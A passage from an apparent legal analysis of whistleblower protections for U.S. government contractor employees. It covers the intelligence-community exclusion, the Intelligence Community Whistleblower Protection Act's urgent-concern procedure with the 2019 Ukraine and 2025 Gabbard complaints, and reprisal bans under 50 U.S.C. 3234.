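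Few complaints lead to a full investigation by the office. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 13 investigations closed by the office's reprisal unit from April to September 2025. Nine concerned reprisal, and investigators upheld the allegation in one of those. Thirteen is so far below the 1,680 complaints that most complaints must end at an earlier stage, although the comparison is rough because the years differ and the military services' own inspectors general investigate some cases. The most recent figures are less detailed. DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), published by the same office under the department's new name, the Department of War, lists 15 investigations completed between October 2025 and March 2026, a total that includes misconduct by senior officials as well as reprisal and restriction.

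The one reprisal case that the office upheld in mid-2025 involved a contractor. A security guard employed by a subcontractor at a Honeywell site in Minneapolis had reported falsified time records, neglected security duties, illegal drug activity, and political and racist comments. The investigators found that Honeywell had directed the subcontractor to remove the guard from the job because of these reports. Contractor cases continue to reach the investigation stage. DoD OIG (2026) lists one about Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, in which a contractor employee alleged that a federal official had directed the company to remove the employee from a contract.

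*The Stats Don't Lie*, an undated article by Lindsay Simmons from when the defense statute still had its old number, reports that the department received 274 reprisal complaints in one half-year, 54 of them under the contractor statute. Only a few led to an investigation, and the department upheld none. If contractor employees still filed about a fifth of complaints in fiscal year 2021, they filed roughly 330 that year. By that rough estimate, one upheld contractor case in six months would be a very small share of the complaints filed.

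An office that investigates only a few complaints cannot show that the rest were unfounded, though some certainly have no merit and others describe an injustice that the statute does not cover. Simmons, whose firm advises contractors, nevertheless took the absence of upheld complaints as evidence that compliance programs work.

A 2017 GAO study gave some reason to doubt the screening. It examined how the office handled civilian and contractor cases, including a random sample of 178 closed in 2015. *GAO Critiques DOD OIG Process for Investigating Whistleblower Retaliation*, a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon, reports that the office dismissed many cases before its formal intake process, although they belonged to a "nondiscretionary" category. About 29 percent of the staff GAO interviewed said they had seen what they believed was bias by someone in the reprisal unit or its management.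 These perceptions do not establish how many decisions were wrong. The findings are about a decade old, and the office may have improved since.

The same study found that contractor investigations took 285 days on average in fiscal year 2015, against a goal of 180. An employee who has not agreed to an extension can sue at day 210, so in a typical case of that period, the employee could have sued more than two months before the investigators finished.

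Mediation has since made some cases faster, as DoD OIG (2020) reported, though both the employer and the employee must agree to it. According to Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved*, settlements have included lump sums, better working conditions and the removal of bad marks from employment records. Settlements make it harder to judge how well the statutes work, because employees who settle get relief without the office upholding their complaints. The count of upheld cases therefore understates how many people get relief, and nobody has published enough to say by how much.

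An employee may still have to wait for a remedy after a favorable finding, because the inspector general can only recommend one and the agency head decides. The inspector general's office released its Honeywell report in the spring of 2025, and in August the Air Force was still reviewing what to do about it, well past the 30 days the statute gives an agency head to decide. Action on a fiscal year 2024 report about another contractor, L.C. Industries, was on hold until a lawsuit ended. The recommendations in both cases were still open at the end of September 2025.

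The figures therefore support most of the criticism that these remedies are strong in law but slow and rarely granted. Formal findings for contractor employees are rare, and investigations have run far past their deadline. The figures don't measure how many employees with good claims go without a remedy, since they leave out the quality of the complaints and the value of the settlements. Jury awards such as Cejka's show that an employee who gets to trial can win substantial money. Intelligence agencies' figures on such complaints are separate.

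Delays could also get worse. Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general in 2025. It also reports that more than 70 percent of the inspector general posts requiring Senate confirmation were vacant when it was written, up from 32 percent when he took office. His budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut funding for inspector general offices in Cabinet departments by an average of 12 percent. The Defense Department has an inspector general again, Platte Moring, but an employee of a civilian agency's contractor may have to bring her complaint to an office with no confirmed head and fewer investigators. She can still sue if nobody has acted on her complaint after 210 days, unless she signed an arbitration agreement and lives where courts enforce such agreements.

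## Whom does the intelligence exclusion leave out?

The missile engineer keeps her protection because her customer is the Air Force's weapons office. If her customer had been the NSA, section 4701 would probably not have covered her report. Sections 4701 and 4712 both contain an exclusion for intelligence work, with nearly identical wording in the U.S. Code. The agency clause makes the section inapplicable to "any element of the intelligence community". The disclosure clause covers employees of such an element's contractors, subcontractors and grantees. Their disclosure loses protection if it relates to an activity of an intelligence element, or if they discovered the information during services provided to one.

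The disclosure clause does not depend on whether the information is classified. Section 4701 does not cover a bookkeeper who reports that her company billed the NSA twice for the same office chairs. It does cover an engineer who reports falsified tests on a classified Air Force aircraft, as long as no intelligence element is involved in the work and she gives her evidence to a listed recipient who may lawfully see it.

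### The agencies on the list

The National Security Act's list of intelligence elements stands in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) and, arranged by department, looks like this:

| Department | Elements of the intelligence community |
|---|---|
| None | Office of the Director of National Intelligence; Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) |
| Defense | NSA; Defense Intelligence Agency; National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; National Reconnaissance Office; other offices that collect specialized national intelligence through reconnaissance programs; the intelligence elements of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force |
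| Justice | The intelligence elements of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration |
| Homeland Security | Office of Intelligence and Analysis; the intelligence element of the Coast Guard |
| Energy | The department's intelligence element |
| State | Bureau of Intelligence and Research |
| Treasury | Office of Intelligence and Analysis |

Half of the 18 elements on the list belong to the Defense Department, so the Pentagon's contractor statute does not cover everyone who works for a Pentagon contractor. The list names large agencies such as the NSA, but for the Army and the other services it gives only "the intelligence elements", without identifying the commands or offices that count. A programmer on an Army contract may have to find out which part of the Army her customer belongs to before she knows which law covers her.

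The Energy Department's entry affects the nuclear-weapons laboratories. If a company that runs a laboratory also does work for the department's intelligence element, it becomes a contractor of that element, and its scientists lose section 4712's protection for reports about that work.

### Who can add to the list

Congress can add an element by amending the definition. It added the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2010 and the Space Force in December 2022. The executive branch can also add one without Congress, because the definition includes any other element of a department or agency that the President designates, or that the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned designate jointly.

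The definition sets no criteria or procedure for making a designation, and it does not require the officials to publish the designation, notify Congress or tell the affected contractors. Other laws or executive orders may impose such steps. Because sections 4701 and 4712 both refer to the definition, a designation changes contractor employees' rights without any amendment to the whistleblower statutes.

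A 2010 edit appears to have widened the President's power to designate intelligence elements. Until then the definition covered elements of "any other department or agency", which suggested a department not already on the list. Congress removed "other", so the President can now more clearly designate another office inside a listed department, such as Defense. He still cannot designate a private company, because it is not part of a department or agency. But if he designated the office that oversees a company's contract, the company would become a contractor of an intelligence element, which matters for an AI lab under government direction.

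The statutes do not address disclosures that an employee made before her employer's government customer was designated an intelligence element. If she reports fraud in March and the designation comes in June, she can argue that her employer was not an intelligence element's contractor when she made the report. That seems the better reading, because otherwise an official could remove protection from a report after receiving it.

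### Three employees

If the missile engineer's company has no intelligence customers, the disclosure clause cannot apply to her, because it covers only employees of contractors for an element of the intelligence community. If the company wins an NSA contract for unrelated work a year later, it becomes such a contractor, but the clause still does not apply to her report about the guidance unit. The report has no connection with an intelligence activity, and she did not discover the false results while working for an intelligence element.

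More combinations are possible when a company works for both the Army and the NSA. For example, its Army customer might be an ordinary supply command, and one of its employees might find overbilling.

| What she reports | She found it while working on the Army contract | She found it while working on the NSA contract |
|---|---|---|
| Overbilling of the Army | Section 4701 protects the report | The exclusion applies |
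| Overbilling of the NSA | The exclusion probably applies | The exclusion applies |

The top right-hand cell shows the harshest result. The Army is losing the money, and the report may contain nothing about intelligence, yet the employee has no claim under section 4701 because she came across the invoices during her NSA work. A colleague on the Army team who found the same invoices would be protected. So an employee of a company that does both kinds of work should keep an unclassified record of how and when she learned of the problem.

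An employee whose company has no intelligence contract may also come across an intelligence activity. For example, a mechanic at a firm that services Air Force transport planes might learn from a crew member that the CIA has been using one of the planes for flights she believes are illegal. The disclosure clause does not apply to her, since her employer is not a contractor of any element, but she may still lack protection. Under the ruling in Sana Kappouta's case, an illegal flight probably does not relate to a maintenance contract just because it involves the same plane. She would have a better argument if the CIA's flights were using up spare parts that the Air Force contract paid for. If the flights created a specific danger to the public, she would not need a link to a contract at all.

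She must also be careful about whom she tells. Section 4701, the defense statute, lacks section 4712's clause on classified information, but section 827(h) of the 2013 act applied the same limit to it. *Enhancement of Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, a page on the federal contracting website Wifcon, reproduces section 827(h).

### Where the wording is unclear

The exclusion played no part in the decisions on Fuerst, Kappouta, Krzesni and Robertson. No court ruling interpreting it was found, though one may exist. The outcome of a case could depend on how a court interprets several of its words.

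"Activity" is one of them. It could mean everything an agency does, including buying office chairs, or only intelligence activity, such as intercepting communications. Under the narrower meaning, a report that a company overcharged the NSA may not relate to an "activity", which is why the lower left-hand cell of the table is marked "probably". The broader meaning is more natural because Congress wrote "an activity" without a qualifier.

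The word "during" in the exclusion could refer to time or to cause. A programmer who works for the Army on Mondays and the NSA on Tuesdays might open an email on a Tuesday that reveals fraud on the Army contract. On a literal reading, she discovered the fraud during services to the NSA. A judge could instead ask whether her NSA work led her to the information. That reading would better fit the purpose of protecting intelligence work.

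The agency clause raises a larger problem, because an intelligence element is a government body, while the ban on reprisals binds companies. The clause might only free the element itself from duties under the section, such as deciding complaints and making sure that contractors inform staff of their rights. Or it might remove all of the element's contracts from the section. Suppose an employee discovers in her company's sales office that the company is rigging a bid for its next NSA contract. If "activity" is read narrowly, the disclosure clause does not exclude her report, because the report does not concern an NSA activity and she did not learn of the rigging while serving the NSA. She is then protected unless the agency clause removes the NSA's contracts from the section. An employee could point out that this broader reading would make much of the disclosure clause unnecessary. The company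 could answer that Congress often repeats itself to be safe.

Section 4712 mentions information discovered during "personal services contractor services" to an element, but the corresponding passage in section 4701 does not. Congress added those words to section 4712 in December 2022, according to the U.S. Code notes. The difference probably has no effect, because a personal services contractor works under a contract anyway. For civilian agencies, the Federal Acquisition Regulation repeats the exclusion in *Scope of subpart* without explaining any of these terms.

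### The government's reasons

The exclusion's legislative record contains almost no reason for it. The Senate's version of the 2013 defense bill strengthened the contractor statute, and the Senate committee's report does not mention excluding intelligence agencies. The House bill had no such provision. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a text. Their joint statement lists four changes to the Senate's version, including that it would "exclude elements of the intelligence community from coverage", but does not explain why. A law-firm article on JD Supra offers only an inference, that the exemption was for "apparent purposes of national security".

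Truthout's *On One-Year Anniversary of Snowden Disclosures, IC Contractors Lack Whistleblower Protections* reports that Tom Devine blames the House Intelligence Committee for removing the protection. Devine is legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers. The joint statement does not identify who asked for the change.

The arguments for the exclusion therefore come mostly from other sources. The Congressional Research Service describes the concern for protecting classified information as the essential distinction between intelligence whistleblowers and others. Section 4701 raises that concern because it lets an employee bring her case before a jury. A dispute about whether a surveillance program broke the law could require both sides to describe the program in court.

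But the exclusion fits that concern badly. It denies protection to the bookkeeper with the office chairs, whose case would reveal no secrets, while protecting the engineer on the secret aircraft, whose case might reveal many. The government can also ask a judge to keep state secrets out of a civil lawsuit. This can defeat an employee's case, but it applies to particular evidence, while the exclusion rules out a whole class of employees before anyone has looked at the evidence.

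When President Obama signed the act, he objected in a statement of 2 January (White House, 2013) that sections 827 and 828, which contained the new contractor protections, could interfere with his authority over executive branch officials. He said he would interpret them as leaving agency heads free to control employees' communications with Congress that were unlawful or would reveal privileged or confidential information. He was objecting to the protections in general and did not mention the exclusion in that passage, but his objection shows why an administration might welcome a law that denied intelligence contractors an open list of recipients for their disclosures. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, replied in *Obama, Bush and Imbalance of Power* that checks and balances fail if the executive branch can keep secrets from Congress.

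In November 2015, Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, gave a different reason why protecting contractors was "complicated". The Intercept (2015) quotes him as saying that a contractor "isn't working for the government", so the government had no direct authority under current law to decide whether the company could fire that person. This was a fair description of the law at the time, but it is a weak reason for keeping the exclusion, because sections 4701 and 4712 give agency heads that authority over other contractors. Litt's superior, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper, had answered "Absolutely, Senator" when asked at a Senate hearing in September 2015 whether a bill to restore the protection should move forward.

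The remaining argument for the exclusion is that intelligence staff can report secrets through their own channels to people with clearances. Until 2018, however, those channels gave contractor employees no protection from dismissal. Whistleblower organizations also object to who runs the channels. Devine complained that the institutions retaliating against intelligence contractors controlled their only hearing, and an advocate quoted by Whistleblower Network News called the accused agency "the prosecutor, judge and jury". The Defense Department's inspector general also belongs to the department whose contracts are in dispute, so the more important loss was access to the independent court that section 4701 offers afterward.

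### The evidence from before 2013

Critics of the exclusion can point to the years from 2008 until it took effect, when employees of NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency contractors could take a claim to a jury. The 2009 stimulus act extended similar protection to employees of CIA and other intelligence contractors paid with stimulus money. Shanna Devine of the Government Accountability Project told The Intercept that no flood of lawsuits or rise in leaks had followed. The joint council of federal inspectors general proposed permanent protection for all government contractors.

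POGO's *Busting the Myth of Whistleblower Protections for IC Contractors* counts 25 cases under the defense provision from 2008 through 2012, including those involving intelligence contractors. The Senate committee's report counts 163 complaints filed with the Pentagon's inspector general from 2009 through 2011, of which the office investigated five. Both figures can be correct if POGO means lawsuits, since few complaints reach a court. Both contradict the prediction that courts would be overwhelmed.

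The two counts are less informative about secrecy because neither separates intelligence contractors from the rest. They don't show whether courts handled 20 sensitive cases safely or saw almost none. The claim about leaks comes from an organization that campaigns for whistleblowers, and The Intercept cites no study for it. Still, the government had several years to collect examples of harm, and neither the negotiators' statement nor Litt's reported remarks included any.

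Some critics have described the exclusion as wider than it is. Wilmoth (2012), in *Congress Slams National Security Whistleblowers Again!*, quoted the disclosure clause but stopped before the word "if", which introduces its two conditions. Without those conditions, an NSA contractor's employees would lose protection for every disclosure, even one about an Army contract that they discovered while doing Army work. In the same article, Stephen Kohn, director of the National Whistleblowers Center, called an exemption from all legal protections "a recipe for disaster". For someone who works only on NSA contracts, the exclusion's practical effect is close to what the shortened quotation describes.

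By 2024 few senators openly defended the exclusion. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2023* (2024) records an 11 to 0 vote for a bill that would have removed the exclusion from both statutes, and contains no argument for keeping it. The House has been less willing to remove it, and the version it passed in 2026 does not cover intelligence contractors, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

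## How can intelligence contractor staff report to Congress?

Suppose a programmer at an NSA contractor discovers that the agency is intercepting Americans' calls without legal authority. Section 4701 doesn't cover her because of its intelligence exclusion, and she can't mail her evidence to a congressional committee because it is classified. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets her take her complaint to an inspector general, who judges whether it is credible. The head of the agency then forwards it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress noted at the time that the lack of such a procedure "may have impaired the flow of information" to those committees.

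The 1998 Act put versions of the reporting procedure into the laws on the CIA and on inspectors general, and Congress added a third in 2010 when it created the inspector general for the whole intelligence community. These are now 50 U.S.C. 3517(d)(5), 5 U.S.C. 416 and 50 U.S.C. 3033(k)(5). The procedure covers contractor employees. Section 416 names them expressly, and since December 2024 it has also covered people who have left the job, if the complaint concerns the time they worked there.

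| Her employer is a contractor of | Inspectors general who can take her complaint |
|---|---|
| The NSA, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency or National Reconnaissance Office | The Defense Department's or the intelligence community's |
| The CIA | The CIA's or the intelligence community's |
| The FBI | The Justice Department's, or the intelligence community's if the work is for the FBI's intelligence element |
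| Another intelligence element | The intelligence community's |

An employee of an ordinary defense contractor can't use this route, even if she finds serious misuse of intelligence. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes a complaint that a defense contractor had used top secret information to make supposedly unclassified products, which it sold to foreign militaries. The inspector general made no decision on the complaint because the complainant's employer did not work for an intelligence element. He referred it to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

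### What counts as an urgent concern

The route is open only for an "urgent concern", which can be any of three things.

The first is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. The programmer's discovery would qualify. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count, such as an analyst's view that the government spends too much on satellites and too little on human spies. The bookkeeper's complaint that her company billed the NSA twice for office chairs probably doesn't qualify either, because the error is not serious or flagrant. She can still take it to the intelligence community's inspector general, who accepts reports of ordinary violations and gross waste from anyone but doesn't have to send hers to Congress.

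The second is a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding of information from it, on a material fact about an intelligence activity. If an agency tells a committee that a satellite passed its tests, and a contractor's engineer knows it failed, she has an urgent concern. She doesn't have to show that the underlying problem is serious or flagrant.

The third is a reprisal, or a threat of one, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

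In December 2022, Congress changed the first category to require an intelligence activity "of the Federal Government" that is a matter of national security, rather than one "involving classified information". Section 3033 has the new wording, as shown in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, an unofficial copy. The printed text of section 416 still has the old wording because Congress reorganized the inspector general laws four days after the amendment, using a text from October 2021. The notes in the U.S. Code list the missing amendment and refer readers to another provision for whether it applies. An NSA contractor's employee can avoid the question of whether the amendment applies to section 416 by complaining to the intelligence community's inspector general, who works under section 3033.

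### From the inspector general to the committees

The programmer must submit her complaint in writing. If she can't, the inspector general has to write down what she tells him. Once she confirms that she intends to report to Congress, he has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. He sends his decision and the complaint to the head of the agency or, if he is the intelligence community's inspector general, to the Director of National Intelligence. That official has seven days to forward both to the intelligence committees, and may add comments. If the programmer confirms her intent on 1 March 2027 and everyone takes all the time allowed, the committees should have her complaint by 21 March.

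Until December 2024, the 14 days ran from the date the inspector general received the complaint. ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still gives the old rule. An employee who relies on it may think the 14 days have begun when she has not yet taken the step that starts them.

A contractor employee can contact the congressional intelligence committees herself if the inspector general does not find her complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately. She must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she plans to contact the committees. She must then get and follow the agency head's directions for contacting the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for these directions, so an agency head can delay her indefinitely by not replying.

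The employee has a few ways to keep the process moving. The inspector general must notify her within three days of each step the inspector general takes. She may also tell any member of the two committees, or their staff, that she has filed a complaint and when, but this permission does not cover the complaint's contents. A committee that knows the date can at least ask what has happened since. Courts are unlikely to help her, because the Act excludes judicial review of actions that the inspector general or the agency head takes under the procedure.

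In practice, the inspector general seems to forward fewer complaints than the statutory text calls for. Read literally, sections 416 and 3033 require him to transmit every complaint he has judged, credible or not. In the flowchart in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's report, he forwards only those that appear credible. If he finds a complaint urgent but not credible, the employee may still take it to the committees with security guidance. If he decides that it is not an urgent concern, the procedure ends there, according to the chart.

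That makes the first decision more important than the second, and the inspector general has not kept them clearly apart. Between October 2025 and March 2026 his office received seven urgent-concern complaints and sent none to Congress:

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Not an urgent concern and not apparently credible | 3 |
| Complainant not covered by the Act | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |
| Still open | 1 |

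One of the rejected complaints was an employment grievance about the handling of a discrimination case, which falls outside the definition. The other two failed largely on the evidence. In one, a former intelligence employee had allegedly told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans illegally, and the inspector general cited contradictory witnesses and missing records. In the other, he noted that the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of what the officials intended. These are reasons to doubt the allegations, but the definition doesn't require proof, and an order to spy on Americans illegally is a serious matter if somebody gave it. By calling such a complaint "not urgent" instead of "not credible", an inspector general can close the employee's direct route to the committees as well as the route through his own office.

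Seven complaints are too few to show how the office treats strong cases, and all seven may have been weak. But 14 days is a short time to investigate a secret program, particularly for an office that reports "substantive delays" in getting information from the agencies and lacks its own technical access to most of their records. The office received new evidence about one of the rejected complaints after the 14 days ended.

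### What the Act leaves out

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 contains no remedy for reprisal, as the Congressional Research Service notes, although the inspector general's 2026 report states that the Act "ensures whistleblowers are protected" when they go to the committees. If the programmer's company fires her for her complaint, the Act lets her report the firing as a further urgent concern, and the committees may then put pressure on the agency. But the Act doesn't require anyone to reinstate her or compensate her for losing the job. To seek either remedy, she would need to use a separate law, the reprisal ban that Congress extended to intelligence contractors in 2018.

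The 2010 law on the intelligence community's inspector general forbids reprisals for complaints to him, but it has no procedure for reversing them. The ban also applies only to "any employee in a position to take such actions", a phrase that fits a private company poorly. A drafting error has since made the law less clear. Section 3033 still defines the third kind of urgent concern by citing the paragraph that used to contain the ban, but in December 2024 Congress renumbered that paragraph and put a rule on classified disclosures in its place. An inspector general would probably still read the citation as referring to the ban, as Congress intended.

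The new rule covers contractor employees who come across classified material they have no clearance to see. If they report it to the inspector general under the proper security procedures, the law treats the report as authorized, and it does not breach their nondisclosure agreements. They must still handle and store the material correctly.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

Two complaints made through this procedure have become public. Both came from people described as intelligence community employees, not contractor staff, but a contractor's employee would use the same procedure.

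On 12 August 2019 the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, received a complaint about a telephone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, for a "favor". Atkinson found that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible, and sent it to the office of the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire. Maguire's office did not forward it to Congress within seven days and instead asked the Justice Department whether it had to.

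The Justice Department concluded that the Director had no duty to send the complaint to the committees. Its opinion, *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (published version dated 24 September 2019), relied on the definition in force at the time, which required an urgent concern to relate to an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the Director. The department reasoned that the President's conversation with a foreign leader was not such an activity.

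Atkinson had reached the opposite conclusion, and on 9 September he wrote to the leaders of the House committee that he had received a complaint alleging an urgent concern (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). The complaint's account of the call became public, and according to PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, it helped to start the first impeachment of President Trump. The House impeached him, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

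The department's reading of the definition is defensible, because a diplomatic call is not obviously an intelligence activity, even if intelligence staff learn about it through their work. The harder problem was who should apply the definition. The Act required the inspector general to judge whether a complaint was credible but did not name anyone to decide whether it met the definition. The Director relied on advice from the executive branch's own lawyers, and this held back a complaint about the head of that branch.

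In March 2022, Congress gave the inspector general who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether it is an urgent concern. If the 2019 dispute happened again, a Director could not use a Justice Department opinion to overrule the inspector general. The current definition in section 3033 also no longer mentions the Director's responsibility and authority. But the problem must still relate to an intelligence activity, so an inspector general could agree with the department that such a call does not qualify, and nobody else in the executive branch could overrule that decision.

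Atkinson's decision is still disputed. In 2026, ODNI accused him of relying on secondhand evidence and biased witnesses in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*. This is a partisan account of a decision that embarrassed the President Gabbard served, but it raises a fair question about how much an inspector general should check in 14 days. The Act requires only that a complaint appear credible, not that it rest on firsthand knowledge.

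### The complaint about Director Gabbard

The second dispute concerned the person in charge of forwarding complaints. In 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's legal office had failed, also for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Gabbard denied any wrongdoing. News outlets citing anonymous sources linked the complaint to an intercepted call in which two foreigners mentioned someone close to President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026), could not immediately confirm this.

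These were the main steps:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint, according to the employee's lawyers |
| 21 May 2025 | The employee files the complaint that the inspector general later sends to Congress |
| June 2025 | The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, judges the allegations and closes the case |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | The inspector general's office asks ODNI at least monthly for security guidance |
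| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard gives final approval for sharing the complaint with a small group of lawmakers |
| Early February 2026 | Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, takes it to them |

The April filing date comes from a letter that Whistleblower Aid (2026) published for the employee. Most of the other dates come from Fox's letter to the committees, which CBS News reported in *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026).

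Johnson at first decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee then chose the direct route, which required the Director's guidance, but the guidance did not come. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that ODNI's general counsel told Fox in the autumn that the complexity of the classification had contributed to the delay. Gabbard told Fox in December that she had not known about the request and would provide the guidance as soon as practicable.

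The complaint reached Congress more than eight months after the May filing. Only the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in each chamber and the leaders of the two intelligence committees) and some of their staff could read it, and they had to return the copy. The Gang of Eight is a much smaller group than the committees named in the Act. Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint, and said officials would ordinarily describe it to the eight only orally.

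Even then, the lawmakers did not see everything. In a letter of 24 February, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), the senior Democrats on the two committees wrote that the complaint was heavily redacted and that Gabbard's office had refused to give them the unredacted intelligence report "due to the assertion of executive privilege". The employee still had no security guidance. In February, Gabbard's general counsel had warned the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material in a briefing he had offered to lawmakers.

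Whether Gabbard broke the law depends on the interpretation of the clause about guidance. It forbids the employee to contact the committees before obtaining directions from the Director. Warner and his House counterpart, Jim Himes, take this to mean that the Director must provide those directions, even for a complaint that the inspector general did not find credible. Their reading is better because otherwise a Director could block any complaint by staying silent. But the clause has no deadline, and Gabbard's office could argue that it was still working on a difficult classification problem. The employee's lawyers threatened to sue for the guidance, according to The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard whistleblower hits her with ultimatum over secret complaint*. They would have had to persuade a judge that the bar on reviewing "an action taken" by the Director does not cover a failure to act.

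The statute made the Director of National Intelligence's conflict of interest hard to avoid. If a complaint creates a conflict for an agency head, section 416 lets the agency head return it to the inspector general, who then sends it to the Director. The agency head decides whether there is a conflict, and the provision doesn't help when the complaint is about the Director. Section 3033, which covers complaints to the intelligence community's inspector general, has no such provision.

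The merits remain in dispute. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, read the complaint and agreed that it was not credible. Warner objected mainly to the delay. Fox wrote that he would probably not find an urgent concern if the same matter came to him now, and noted that Johnson's office had closed the case without investigating further. The closure is weak evidence that the allegation was not an urgent concern, because an office can drop a serious allegation for lack of proof. Two inspectors general looked at the same allegations and differed on whether they met the definition, which shows how much the 2022 amendment depends on who holds the office. Fox has since announced a full review of the whistleblower process, according to *Urgent intel review after shocking Tulsi discovery*, an article by the conservative advocacy group ACLJ.

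Gabbard left office in June 2026. A pending bill would address the delay that her case exposed. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 306 of the bill would require inspectors general to give an employee security guidance within seven days of learning that she intends to contact the committees. The guidance would come from the inspector general instead of an official who might be the subject of the complaint. The committee's summary does not mention complaints that an inspector general has ruled not urgent, so the bill may not help an employee whose case ends with that ruling.

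## What protects intelligence contractor staff from dismissal and loss of clearance?

Suppose the programmer at the NSA contractor reports the illegal interception to an inspector general, and her company fires her a week later. The 1998 Act let her report to Congress but provides no way to get her job back, and section 4701 doesn't protect her because of the intelligence exclusion. She may get help from 50 U.S.C. 3234, which bans retaliatory dismissals, and 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), which bans retaliatory decisions about security clearances. Both provisions grew out of a presidential order that did not mention contractors.

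### Presidential Policy Directive 19

President Obama signed the directive on 10 October 2012. It forbade reprisals against intelligence employees who reported a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to the public. They could report to a supervisor in their chain of command, the head of their agency, an inspector general or the Director of National Intelligence. Each agency's inspector general had to investigate complaints of reprisal, and employees who lost could appeal, according to a press article in a file that the National Reconnaissance Office (2019) released.

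The directive excluded the FBI and members of the armed forces, and it didn't define "employee". The Director's rules for carrying it out may have given contractors some protection. The Congressional Research Service states that the rules, like the directive, don't mention contractors, but a footnote in its report gives a definition of "employee" from the rules that includes them. That definition seems to belong to the part on clearances. If so, a contractor's analyst could complain that an agency had taken away her clearance in retaliation, but not that her company had fired her.

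Congress wrote the directive's main protections into statute in July 2014 and extended them to contractor employees in January 2018. A president therefore cannot remove these protections just by withdrawing the directive, because only Congress can repeal a statute.

### The contractors that section 3234 covers

50 U.S.C. § 3234 protects employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees of a "covered intelligence community element". That term covers fewer agencies than the intelligence exclusion does.

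| Whom the contractor works for | Sections 4701 and 4712 | Section 3234 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, NSA, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office, ODNI | Excluded | Covered |
| The FBI's intelligence element | Excluded | Not covered |
| The other 11 intelligence elements, such as those of the Army and the Treasury | Excluded | Covered only if the President has determined that the unit's principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence |

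An employee whose company works only for Army intelligence may therefore be protected by neither section 4701 nor section 3234. The Congressional Research Service describes section 3234 as covering every intelligence element except the FBI's. That is correct only if the President has made a determination for each of the other 11, and section 3234 does not show whether he has. The Service also says that the 2018 law protects FBI contractors. Since section 3234 excludes the FBI, their protection would have to come from another part of that law.

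### The reports and reprisals it covers

Section 3234 protects the programmer more broadly in some ways than section 4701. It covers reports of any violation of federal law, even one unrelated to a contract, so the argument that defeated Sana Kappouta would not arise. Since March 2022 it has also covered "mismanagement", not only "gross mismanagement". A lawyer with a warning like Karen Fuerst's would still need evidence that something had gone wrong, but she wouldn't need to show that the error was beyond reasonable debate. The bookkeeper who found the double billing for office chairs can also use the section, because it isn't limited to serious problems or intelligence activities.

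The list of people who can receive a protected disclosure differs from the one in section 4701. It includes the Director of National Intelligence, the relevant inspectors general, and the congressional intelligence committees and their individual members. An employee can also tell any supervisor in her direct chain of command, even one whose job doesn't include dealing with misconduct. Outside that chain, she can tell a supervisor at the agency or the company who is responsible for the subject of her disclosure. That wording could exclude a junior auditor who supervises nobody, though he would qualify under section 4701 if his duties include finding misconduct. The list also omits the Government Accountability Office, the Justice Department and members of Congress who do not sit on an intelligence committee.

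Congress settled several other disputes in the employee's favor in 2022. Her report is protected even if she made it orally, while off duty or as part of her normal work, or if someone had already revealed the same information. It is also protected if the supervisor she told took part in the mismanagement or abuse, a question the Eleventh Circuit had left open under section 4712. That clause mentions mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority and public danger but not violations of law. The better reading is that she may still report to a supervisor who broke the law, since the list of recipients does not exclude such supervisors.

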